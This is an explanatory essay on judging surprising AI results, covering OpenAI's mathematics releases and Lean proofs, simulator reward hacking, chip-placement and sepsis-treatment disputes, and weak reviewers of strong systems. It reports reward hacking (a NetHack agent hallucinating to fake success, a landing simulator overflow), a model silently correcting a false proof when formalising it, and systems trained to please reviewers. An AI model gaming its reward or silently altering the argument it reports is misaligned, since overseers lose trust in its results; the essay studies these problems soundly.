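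People have to check the other 58% or so by reading them. In its description of the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi noted that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. News reports differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credited outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

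Few people had read most of the 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals can't be used to estimate the error rate. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about those without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

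Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. For results without a formal proof, the failures affect how far a reader should trust the successes. Suppose 4,000 attempts produce 300 correct proofs and 3,700 wrong ones, and a reviewer accepts all the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones. The reviewer accepts 374 proofs, of which 74, or about a fifth, are wrong. That share would be smaller if the model gave no proof for most of the problems it could not solve. If a result has a Lean proof of the right statement, the number of failed attempts doesn't matter.

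Outsiders have confirmed parts of the formalised work. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics against a single version of mathlib, Lean's main library. Aryal wanted to measure the proofs' structure rather than audit them, but compiling them shows that an outsider can run many of them. Jeroen Zuiddam has extended one result, a faster method of matrix multiplication, from the complex numbers, for which OpenAI had formalised it, to every field (a type of number system). *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) cites his Lean project.

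Checking that the formal statements match the manuscripts' claims has taken longer. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) later reviewed 38 of the families and labelled 19 as having a formalised main result, but its reviewers did not compile the Lean files and inspected only parts of some of the 19. Another outsider, Tejpal Virk, has set up a review called Math Vet to compare the formal and informal statements across the release. For now, a Lean proof from this collection is strong evidence for the formal statement but somewhat weaker evidence for the claim in the abstract.

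### When the paper and the formal proof differ

Even if the theorem is translated correctly, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The theorem was that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

The false proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. The model silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a Lean proof that compiled. The theorem was now verified, but the user still had a wrong argument for it.

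Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound from the paper's by a different argument.

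None of this shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper, because the Lean proof may support only a weaker version of it.

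Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. This rules out a fully automatic guarantee for all texts, but people can still check a particular paper, as the researchers did.

The same company's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, led to a dispute about the statement itself. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks mathematicians to show that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence part. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remained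 unpublished.

A critic replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes this type of existence proof, which shows that a series of approximations has a limit but not that the limit has the required properties. The objection does not dispute the proof itself, but if it is correct, OpenAI's model solved an easier problem than the prize problem. Lean cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about what the prize problem means.

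A correct result may also matter less than it seems. The number of steps in the new matrix method grows roughly as n^2.25 for large n-by-n matrices, but a commenter quoted by thezvi had not found a case where it was faster in practice. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier release in which all ten results had Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which a proof checker cannot detect.

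Mathematicians also want proofs they can learn from. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's formal proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, denied that the October release advances the subject at all. That goes too far if the results are correct, since others have already built on at least one of them. But a million lines of code that nobody understands are of limited use for solving new problems.

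### Simulators and laboratories

An engineer can test a strange design in a simulator before building it. The result depends on equations and a scoring rule that people wrote, and a system that tries millions of options may find one that exploits a mistake in either. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted.

Dharna and colleagues include a game-playing program that used drug-induced hallucinations to be scored as successful without completing its task. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training programs to play the dungeon game NetHack, describes such a case. The program had to find a character called the Oracle, and the scoring rule counted a success when the Oracle's symbol appeared beside the player. The program learned to eat the remains of a hallucinogenic fungus, which makes monsters appear as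 other characters, and then to look for a monster that resembled the Oracle.

Earlier methods had made no progress on this task without human demonstrations, so someone who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the program had found a brilliant route through the dungeon. Watching one game would have corrected that impression, and a second scoring rule based on the Oracle's true location would also have exposed the trick.

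The exploit can be harder to spot when the simulator gets the physics wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), an earlier collection by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes a program meant to brake landing aircraft while keeping the force on them low. The program found settings that produced a force too large for the computer to store, which the simulator recorded as zero. The landing therefore counted as perfectly gentle, although the force would have destroyed a real aircraft.

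Surprising scores are sometimes right, though such cases are a good reason to distrust them. Dharna and colleagues mention algorithm-proposed experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. The best-known examples come from Melvin, a program that Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2016) presented in *Automated Search for New Quantum Experiments*. Melvin combined optical components such as crystals, mirrors and beam splitters, calculated the quantum state of the light that would emerge, and kept arrangements with the properties the researchers wanted.

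The physicists had been trying to design an experiment that would entangle three photons, with three possible values for each photon instead of the usual two. Entanglement links the photons' measured properties more closely than classical physics allows. When Melvin reported a solution, Krenn first thought the program had a bug. But the arrangement was short enough for the team to follow the light through each component. Erhard, Malik and colleagues (2018) then built the experiment and measured the three-photon state.

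There were reasons to treat the two designs differently before anyone built anything. Melvin used well-tested equations under ordinary conditions, and people could repeat its calculation by hand. The landing program's success depended on an extreme force that the simulator was not designed to handle. An engineer can check for this kind of problem by inspecting the largest and smallest values in a simulation, changing the design slightly to see whether the advantage disappears, and running the design in a simulator written by someone else.

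A laboratory result applies only to the design that people built. An experiment showed that Melvin's arrangement for three photons worked, but the program's next proposal would need its own calculation and experiment.

### The dispute over chip layouts

Computer chips can also be tested physically, but the test is too slow to run after every design choice. Designers must place large components, mainly blocks of memory called macros, before software arranges the much smaller parts and connects them. Good placement gives short wires, fast signals and low power use. *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, 2021) describes a program that learned to place macros by trial and error. Dharna and colleagues list this among the successes of reinforcement learning, but other chip researchers dispute that it was a success.

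A full evaluation of a layout can take many hours, so Google's program learned from a proxy:

$$\text{reward} = -\,\text{wire length} - \lambda \cdot \text{congestion} - \gamma \cdot \text{density}$$

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts. After training the program, Mirhoseini and colleagues used commercial design software to measure timing, power, area and wiring on blocks of Google's own AI chips. They reported that in under six hours the program produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on all the main measures. Some layouts had a rounded arrangement of macros that people would not normally draw.

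Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They could not use Google's private chip designs, so they used public ones and rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released. They compared it with methods including commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and keeps mostly the helpful ones. Simulated annealing usually achieved a better proxy score than Google's method, and the commercial software usually produced better finished layouts. They also found that the proxy score predicted the final measurements poorly.

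Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher then at the design-software company Synopsys, argued in a 2024 article that Google's original comparison had used weak baselines and withheld too much data. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied the same year in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They said Cheng and colleagues had skipped the pre-training on other chip blocks that lets the method learn from experience, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on outdated chip technology. They also pointed out that Google had used the method's layouts in several generations of its chips, and that Markov's employer sold competing software.

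The reply about pre-training is strong, since learning from earlier blocks was a central claim of the original paper. Commercial use is weaker evidence because it shows only that the layouts were good enough to manufacture. Google had an incentive to choose the best layouts it had, but outsiders cannot see how the alternatives would have performed on the same blocks. *Nature*, which published the original paper, attached a warning note to it in 2023, then removed the note after a review and published an addendum by the developers in 2024.

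The paper therefore stands, but the claim that its method beats the best alternatives is still disputed. The two sides mostly tested different versions of the method on different chips. A fair test would give each method the same blocks and a stated budget of time and computing power, let its own developers tune it, and compare the finished layouts rather than the proxy scores. Google could run this test on its retired chips without revealing current designs.

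### Research ideas before and after testing

Experts usually have to judge whether a research idea is new and likely to work before there are any results, much as Go professionals judge a strange move before the game continues. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared such judgements of human and AI ideas in language-technology research. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea, and an AI system wrote ideas on the same topics. Another program rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 researchers rated them without knowing their origin.

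On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. Reviewers rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Reviewers agreed with one another only a little more often than they would have by guessing, so the rating of any single idea was unreliable. The human participants had limited time, and many said the idea they submitted was not their best.

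In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. Each spent more than 100 hours on experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The average overall score fell from about 5.4 to 3.4 for the AI ideas and from about 4.6 to 4.0 for the human ideas.

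Scores may have fallen partly because reviewers hold finished papers to stricter standards than proposals, but that applies to both groups. The AI ideas lost roughly 1.4 points more than the human ones, and they also lost significantly more on novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. Reviewers of a finished paper can see whether the experiments were thorough and whether the method beat simple alternatives, while reviewers of a proposal have to guess, however persuasive it is.

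The human ideas' small lead after testing is uncertain, because there were only 43 projects and the later scores also depend on who did the work. The evidence is stronger that the AI ideas lost their earlier lead. This result is specific to an AI system from 2024. Newer systems may have better ideas, but ratings of their proposals alone would not show that.

More recently, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI agents do the research as well. They gave the agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both.

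The original authors have spent months on the same problem, so they are well placed to notice an experiment that runs correctly but fails to answer the question. But they may undervalue an approach unlike their own. Kirgis and colleagues could reduce this risk by asking other experts to grade the agents' papers and the original ones together, without telling them which was which. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and developers have since released stronger models.

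Open-ended research is still harder to check than the work in the October mathematics release. A model working on mathematics can try thousands of precisely stated problems, and a checker can reject every invalid proof. In open-ended research, the agent must also decide which experiment would answer the question, and running the code cannot show whether it chose well.

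## Medicine: judging a treatment strategy nobody has followed

A hospital cannot try a strange treatment on thousands of patients just to see what happens, the way a Go program can try a strange move in thousands of games. Researchers usually start from the records of patients treated in other ways and estimate how they would have done under the new strategy. A well-documented example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses for patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

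Sepsis can lower blood pressure until organs fail. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Traditionally they give fluids first and add vasopressors if the pressure stays low, but the right balance is still in dispute, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability that uses the AI Clinician as its example. An unusual dose is therefore not obviously a mistake.

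### How the AI Clinician learned

In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (2019), Komorowski describes how he built the program from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston.

1. He split each patient's stay into four-hour periods and grouped similar sets of measurements, such as blood pressure and blood-test results, into 750 states.
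2. He divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, including none, which made 25 possible actions. The top fluid level was anything above 530 millilitres in four hours.
3. He set a reward of +100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who was not. Nothing before the end earned a reward, and each period of delay multiplied the final reward by 0.99.
4. Using 80% of the patients, he counted how often each action in each state led to each of the other states.
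5. An algorithm called policy iteration calculated the average reward that a strategy would earn from every state, then switched each state to the action with the best average. It repeated this until no switch helped.

The last step gives an exact solution, as a tablebase does, but only for the model. The rules of chess are known, whereas the model's rules are counts from a limited number of patients. More than 70% of the possible combinations of state and action never occurred. If one very ill patient happened to recover after an unusual dose, the algorithm could wrongly rate that dose as effective. Komorowski therefore discarded combinations that occurred five times or fewer.

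On average, the resulting strategy would have given patients less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did. The doctors gave no vasopressor in 83% of the four-hour periods, while the program would have put more patients on a low dose.

Komorowski estimated the value of the doctors' decisions at 51.9 and the program's at 87.7. Digital Health's *Imperial College scientists create AI system to help treat sepsis* (2018) reported a claim that the program's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a paper on how clinicians respond to such advice, cites a possible fall in mortality from about 13% to about 5%. All these figures are estimates, because no patient had received treatment on the program's advice.

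The 87.7 looks too good. The average patient's history lasted about 14 periods, so with the 0.99 discount a strategy that saved everyone would score only about 87, unless it also shortened their stays. Either the program would prevent nearly every death or the estimate comes mostly from patients with unusually short stays. Komorowski picked the final model from 500 candidates by their estimated results on the 3,417 Boston patients he had held back from training, which risks the optimizer's curse. He reduced that risk by ranking the candidates on a cautious lower bound and then testing the winner on about 80,000 patients from other American hospitals. It again appeared to do better than the doctors.

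### Estimating results from other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one strategy would perform from records of decisions that people made by another. The usual method, importance sampling, gives most weight to the patients whose treatment happened to agree with the new strategy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

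$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients, $R_n$ is patient $n$'s final reward, and $w_n$ is that patient's weight. For each decision, the formula divides the probability that the new strategy would choose the recorded action, $\pi_e$, by the probability that doctors would choose it in that state, $\pi_b$, then multiplies these ratios to get the weight. If the new strategy always picks one action in a given state, a single mismatch with the recorded actions makes the weight zero, and the patient's outcome doesn't contribute to the estimate.

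Suppose there are 20,000 patient histories, each with five decisions, and 20% of patients would die under the new strategy. The table shows how much evidence remains, depending on how often doctors choose the recommended action at each step.

| Doctors choose the recommended action | Histories that match throughout | Weight of each | Standard error of the estimated death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | about 6,550 | 3 | 0.5 points |
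| 50% | 625 | 32 | 1.6 points |
| 30% | about 49 | 412 | 5.7 points |
| 10% | 0.2 | 100,000 | no usable estimate |

In the last row, the chance that even one history matches is only about 18%. If one does and the patient survived, the formula gives 100,000 × 100 / 20,000 = 500, on a scale that stops at 100. Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski used, divides by the total of the weights instead of by $N$. It would give 100, meaning that everybody survives, based on one patient. Longer histories match less often. With 14 decisions instead of five, even 80% agreement at each step leaves only about 880 of the 20,000 histories.

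The less familiar a strategy is, the less evidence the records contain about it. Gottesman and colleagues trained a similar program on sepsis patients from the same Boston database. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, and those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even for a strategy of always doing what doctors most often did in each state, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

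Komorowski tried to keep more patients in the calculation by treating the program as if it followed its own recommendation 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions. But each disagreement between the doctor and the program cuts the top of the fraction by a factor of about 2,400, so patients whose doctors disagreed with the program usually count for very little.

### Patients who look alike in the records

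Even data from many matching patients can mislead if doctors chose treatments for reasons nobody recorded. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but a doctor at the bedside can see that half are severely ill. A drug lowers the risk of death from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Deaths | Death rate |
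|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 450 | 50 | 135 + 4 = 139 | 27.8% |
| Did not receive it | 50 | 450 | 20 + 45 = 65 | 13.0% |

The drug helps every kind of patient, yet patients who received it died at more than twice the rate of those who didn't. Statisticians call this confounding, and a program that learned from these records would advise against the drug. Importance sampling doesn't help, because all 1,000 patients are in the same recorded state. Adding more patients would only make the wrong answer more precise. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can show that the records include every confounder, so researchers have to ask clinicians what else influenced their decisions.

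This kind of bias would not explain why the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor, since sicker patients get more of it and it would look harmful in the records. It might help explain why the program recommended less fluid.

Gottesman and colleagues saw a related error in their own experiments, where programs tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried, looked better by comparison. A clinician can spot this mistake at once, but the same error could also lead a program to recommend a slightly low dose of fluid for a moderately ill patient, which would be harder to spot.

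### The critics and the developers

In February 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues drew attention to an awkward result in the original paper in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In most of the 500 models, a strategy of giving no fluid and no vasopressor to anyone scored higher than the doctors did. Gottesman and colleagues had run into the same problem the year before. A no-treatment strategy scores well because the only patients who match it are those doctors thought well enough to leave untreated, and most of them survive.

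Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, gave the same explanation and added that their program was very different from a no-treatment strategy, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This fairly defends the program but not the method. If the method can rank a plainly dangerous strategy above the doctors' own, a high score is weak evidence for any other strategy, even when the bias is smaller.

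Jeter and colleagues also argued that importance sampling had taught the program to avoid recommending treatment in hard cases. This is not quite right, because the program learned by policy iteration. Importance sampling was used only afterwards, to help choose the final model from the 500, but it could have favored a model whose recommendations differed from doctors' decisions for patients who later died.

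The critics had built their own version of the program, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In one case it recommended nothing for many hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. The developers replied that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one hand-picked case proves little. Both points are sound, but another of the critics' objections applies to the original program. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover after a vasopressor within one four-hour period. The summary of that period may then show normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, from which the program could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. The developers accepted that four hours was "quite coarse".

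The developers had a stronger case on rewards. Jeter and colleagues wanted the program rewarded for restoring blood pressure as well as for survival. The developers replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and that treatments which improve such short-term measures can make survival worse. They then cited a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment improved control of shock. The trial supports one part of the program's advice, but control of shock is itself a short-term measure.

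Another piece of evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the program's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues had already tested this kind of comparison with their own program. They drew the same graph for a strategy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and both produced a similar U-shaped curve. Very sick patients get large doses and often die, so almost any strategy that usually recommends small doses will appear to match the survivors' treatment. The developers also acknowledged that their version wrongly counted a patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended, and later a litre less, as having been treated exactly as advised.

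The developers reported, as evidence of safety, that in 513 of the 750 states doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This rules out many bizarre doses. But if doctors choose the recommended action 5% of the time at each of five steps, only about three patient histories in ten million will match the recommendations throughout. A course of treatment may therefore consist of familiar doses and still be one that nobody has followed.

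The recommendations also depended on how the program grouped patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted their patients into 100 states several times, starting the sorting algorithm from different random points, and the resulting programs agreed on only about 26% of treatment choices. Komorowski's thesis shows that different groupings changed the AI Clinician's strategy too. Some of these strategies may be equally good, as with the two opening moves that different versions of AlphaZero settled on, but nobody can try the alternatives on patients to check.

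The AI Clinician's developers agreed that it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed testing on current patients. Some of them took part in a 2022 study of its safety by Festor and colleagues. A later paper cites that study and the critique by Jeter and colleagues as documenting the risk of unsafe recommendations in unusual cases.

### What doctors do with the advice

In practice a doctor would see the recommendation and could reject it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 experiment by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, used 24 patient scenarios, chosen partly so that the AI Clinician's doses matched the original doctors' in some and differed in others. Such studies measure how much advice and explanations change a prescription. As with the grandmasters' puzzles, moving closer to the program's answer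 is an improvement only if that answer is right.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) also measured the quality of the decisions. The study used a different program, which finds similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In records of 6,928 patients, the program appeared to do better than doctors overall. But where the plausible treatments differed widely from one another, its recommendations had a slightly lower estimated value than the doctors' decisions, though that gap could have been due to chance.

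The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians four to six difficult cases each. Five sepsis experts, who had not seen the program's advice, had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Each physician saw one form of advice, and received no advice on one randomly chosen case.

| Advice shown | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
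|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms of advice was significantly better than no advice. A single recommendation came closest, and it was significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Physicians did surprisingly well given that the recommendations were mostly poor. Many chose a treatment one step away from the program's, such as the same fluid with a different level of vasopressor. When the advice was poor, these neighbouring choices were right much more often than choices further away. A few physicians wrote that disagreeing with the program had made them look at the patient again.

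Physicians had trouble telling when to accept a recommendation outright. They chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was about the same whether the advice was good or poor. The experiment did not test explanations, so a good one might help them tell the difference.

The experts' ratings are a reasonable standard for catching ordinary mistakes but a bad one for judging an unfamiliar treatment that is better than current practice. If the program had found such a treatment, the panel would probably have rated it low, and physicians who rejected it would have scored well. A panel of Go professionals in 2015 would also have rated the early corner invasion low. Go players could find out whether the invasion worked by playing it, but the vignettes had no patients whose survival could show that the panel was wrong.

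### What a trial would settle

Evaluation on old records is still common. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, a 2025 study in *JAMA* of when to start the drug vasopressin also relied on weighted importance sampling. Some simpler tools are easier to check. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, describes an early program that predicted patients' fluid needs on their second day in intensive care with 77.8% accuracy. Doctors can compare such a forecast with what happened a day later. But if they compare it with the fluid that other doctors gave, a forecast scores well by matching current practice.

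Testing on current patients doesn't remove confounding by itself. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters that involved TREWS, which warns of sepsis but doesn't recommend doses. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Some of that difference may not be due to the alerts, because clinicians may have responded faster on well-staffed wards or to patients with clearer symptoms. The same review reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used rival, caught only 33% of sepsis cases in an independent test and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

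Imperial BRC (2018), the research centre that announced the AI Clinician, said the next step was to try it in British hospitals with real-time data. A hospital can begin by running such a program without showing doctors its recommendations, to see how often it disagrees with them and whether it ever recommends something dangerous. This doesn't show whether the program's recommendations are better than the doctors' decisions, because patients still receive the doctors' treatment.

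In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' doctors see the advice. Both groups then have similar numbers of severely ill patients, even if the records omit what makes them so ill. If the program really cut mortality from 13% to 5%, a trial with about 200 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 17%, which would still save many lives, a trial would need about 2,600 patients in each group.

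Such a trial would show whether giving doctors the advice helps patients, but it could reveal little about the unfamiliar recommendations. Doctors might follow the program only when it agreed with them, and the two groups would then receive nearly the same treatment. In a more direct design, doctors would record their plan first, and when the program disagreed, researchers would randomly assign the patient to one of the two plans. Ethics committees would probably allow this only where doctors consider both plans reasonable, which excludes the strangest recommendations. Researchers could work toward those in stages, widening the permitted range of doses slightly each time patients on the program's plan had done no worse.

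## Whether a weaker judge can evaluate a stronger system

Suppose a government asks an AI system how to keep its electricity supply reliable as demand grows over the next 25 years. The system recommends closing several working power stations early and spending the savings on cables to a neighbouring country. Energy experts would not have chosen this plan, and the system's explanation doesn't convince them. The government can carry out only one plan, so nobody will see what would have happened under the alternative, and serious shortages may not appear for 15 years. The government therefore has less evidence to go on than even the developers of the AI Clinician, who had records of thousands of patients and knew who was alive after 90 days.

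### What the game checks become

A Go program's value estimate predicts a score that the rules define. Nobody can train a system on how reliable the power supply will be in 25 years, so its estimate has to predict a proxy, as in Google's chip-layout work. One possible proxy is the reserve margin, the spare capacity left when demand peaks. The new cables raise the calculated margin, but they supply nothing if the neighbour runs short in the same cold week. There is also no large collection of finished 25-year plans to check the system's calibration against.

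A Go program can compute exactly what the board will look like after each move, so its search has to estimate only who is winning. A planning system's search must also predict what each step leads to, using a model of the world learned from data. If that model uses a demand growth rate of 2% a year and the true rate is 3%, demand after 25 years will have risen by 109% instead of 64%, and a plan sized for the forecast will cover only 78% of it. Simulating 10,000 futures doesn't correct the error if they all use the same growth rate. Analysts can vary that rate, but they can't test assumptions they haven't thought to question.

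Some questions about the plan have nearly exact answers. Engineers can calculate whether the cables will overload, because the physics is well tested, but not whether the neighbour will be willing to sell.

Reviewers of such plans can learn little from results about whether their judgments were right. A Go professional learns the outcome of thousands of games, usually within hours, while an official may see only one or two plans finish in a career. Each outcome is also weak evidence. Suppose a good plan avoids serious shortages 70% of the time and a poor one 50%, and the official initially thinks the plan is equally likely to be good or poor. A success raises the chance that it was good from 50% to only 58%.

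Officials can get some earlier evidence by asking the system for predictions that can be checked within a few years, such as the cost of the first cable or how much the neighbour exports in the next cold winter. If these are badly wrong, the government can stop before closing the power stations. Correct early predictions are less informative, because the system may be right about construction costs but wrong about politics 15 years later.

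### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

Someone might accept the plan simply because the system has outperformed people at many other tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines this kind of confidence in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He writes that he cannot predict Garry Kasparov's moves against a weaker grandmaster, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city may not know where the friend driving will turn but can still expect to reach the airport.

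Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares surprising moves from two chess players, Deep Blue and an imaginary player called RandomBlue. A person assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The person's forecast is therefore the same for both players. But Deep Blue chooses the move it rates highest, so a surprising move from it suggests that it found something better than the person had seen. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a bad move that came up by chance.

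This can be true even though surprising moves in the earlier example were much more often mistakes. If each of the 180 sound surprising moves gains two percentage points of win probability over the move an expert expected, and each of the 20 mistakes loses five, the average surprising move still gains 1.3 points. Surprising moves can therefore be better on average than the expected ones and still be worth checking for mistakes.

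A program's strength is evidence that its move is good only if the program is working as intended. When a bug made Deep Blue play a random rook move, its usual strength was no reason to think the move was good.

Yudkowsky's passenger has to know that the friend wants to get them to the airport, drives well enough to do so, and knows the city. In chess, the rules fix the system's aim and a long record of games shows its skill. For the electricity plan, neither the system's aim nor its skill is established. Training may have taught the system to raise the reserve margin or please reviewers, in which case its skill is a reason to expect those results rather than a reliable supply. Its record may consist of coding, mathematics and short forecasts, which don't test whether it understands how a neighbouring government will behave in 15 years.

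The system's record on similar decisions would help more. Researchers could give a system only the information available in 1995, ask it to choose between energy plans governments were considering then, and compare its predictions with what happened. This test is hard to run fairly because a model trained on later text may already know the outcomes, and researchers can observe the results of only the plans that governments adopted.

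### The argument that evaluation is easier

People who cannot rely on a record have to judge the plan itself. Jan Leike, who was leading alignment research at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that this kind of judgement is often feasible. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and he wanted AI systems to do much of it while people checked their work. His argument has four steps:

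1. In most fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it.
2. This is probably true of alignment research too.
3. People with AI assistance can keep this advantage as the systems they evaluate improve.
4. People can therefore train systems on work they can evaluate and discard the rest.

The first step has a lot of support. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Leike adds sports, where spectators can tell who is ahead, and phones, which buyers can compare without being able to build one. But spectators mostly rely on the score. Without a score, even Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang thought a game was one-sided when AlphaGo rated it nearly even.

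Leike's best evidence on difficult intellectual work comes from the AI conference NeurIPS. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet two committees that considered the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement, about 46% of the papers that one committee accepts would be rejected by the other. The reviewers' verdicts therefore reflect more than chance, but their verdict on a single paper near the borderline is unreliable. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, since they may share tastes.

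For the second step, Leike points out that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. That is a fair point about the field as a whole, but a field may take years of testing and argument to recognise good work. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* notes that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. The same is true of the electricity plan, where the cable calculations are much easier to check than the political forecast.

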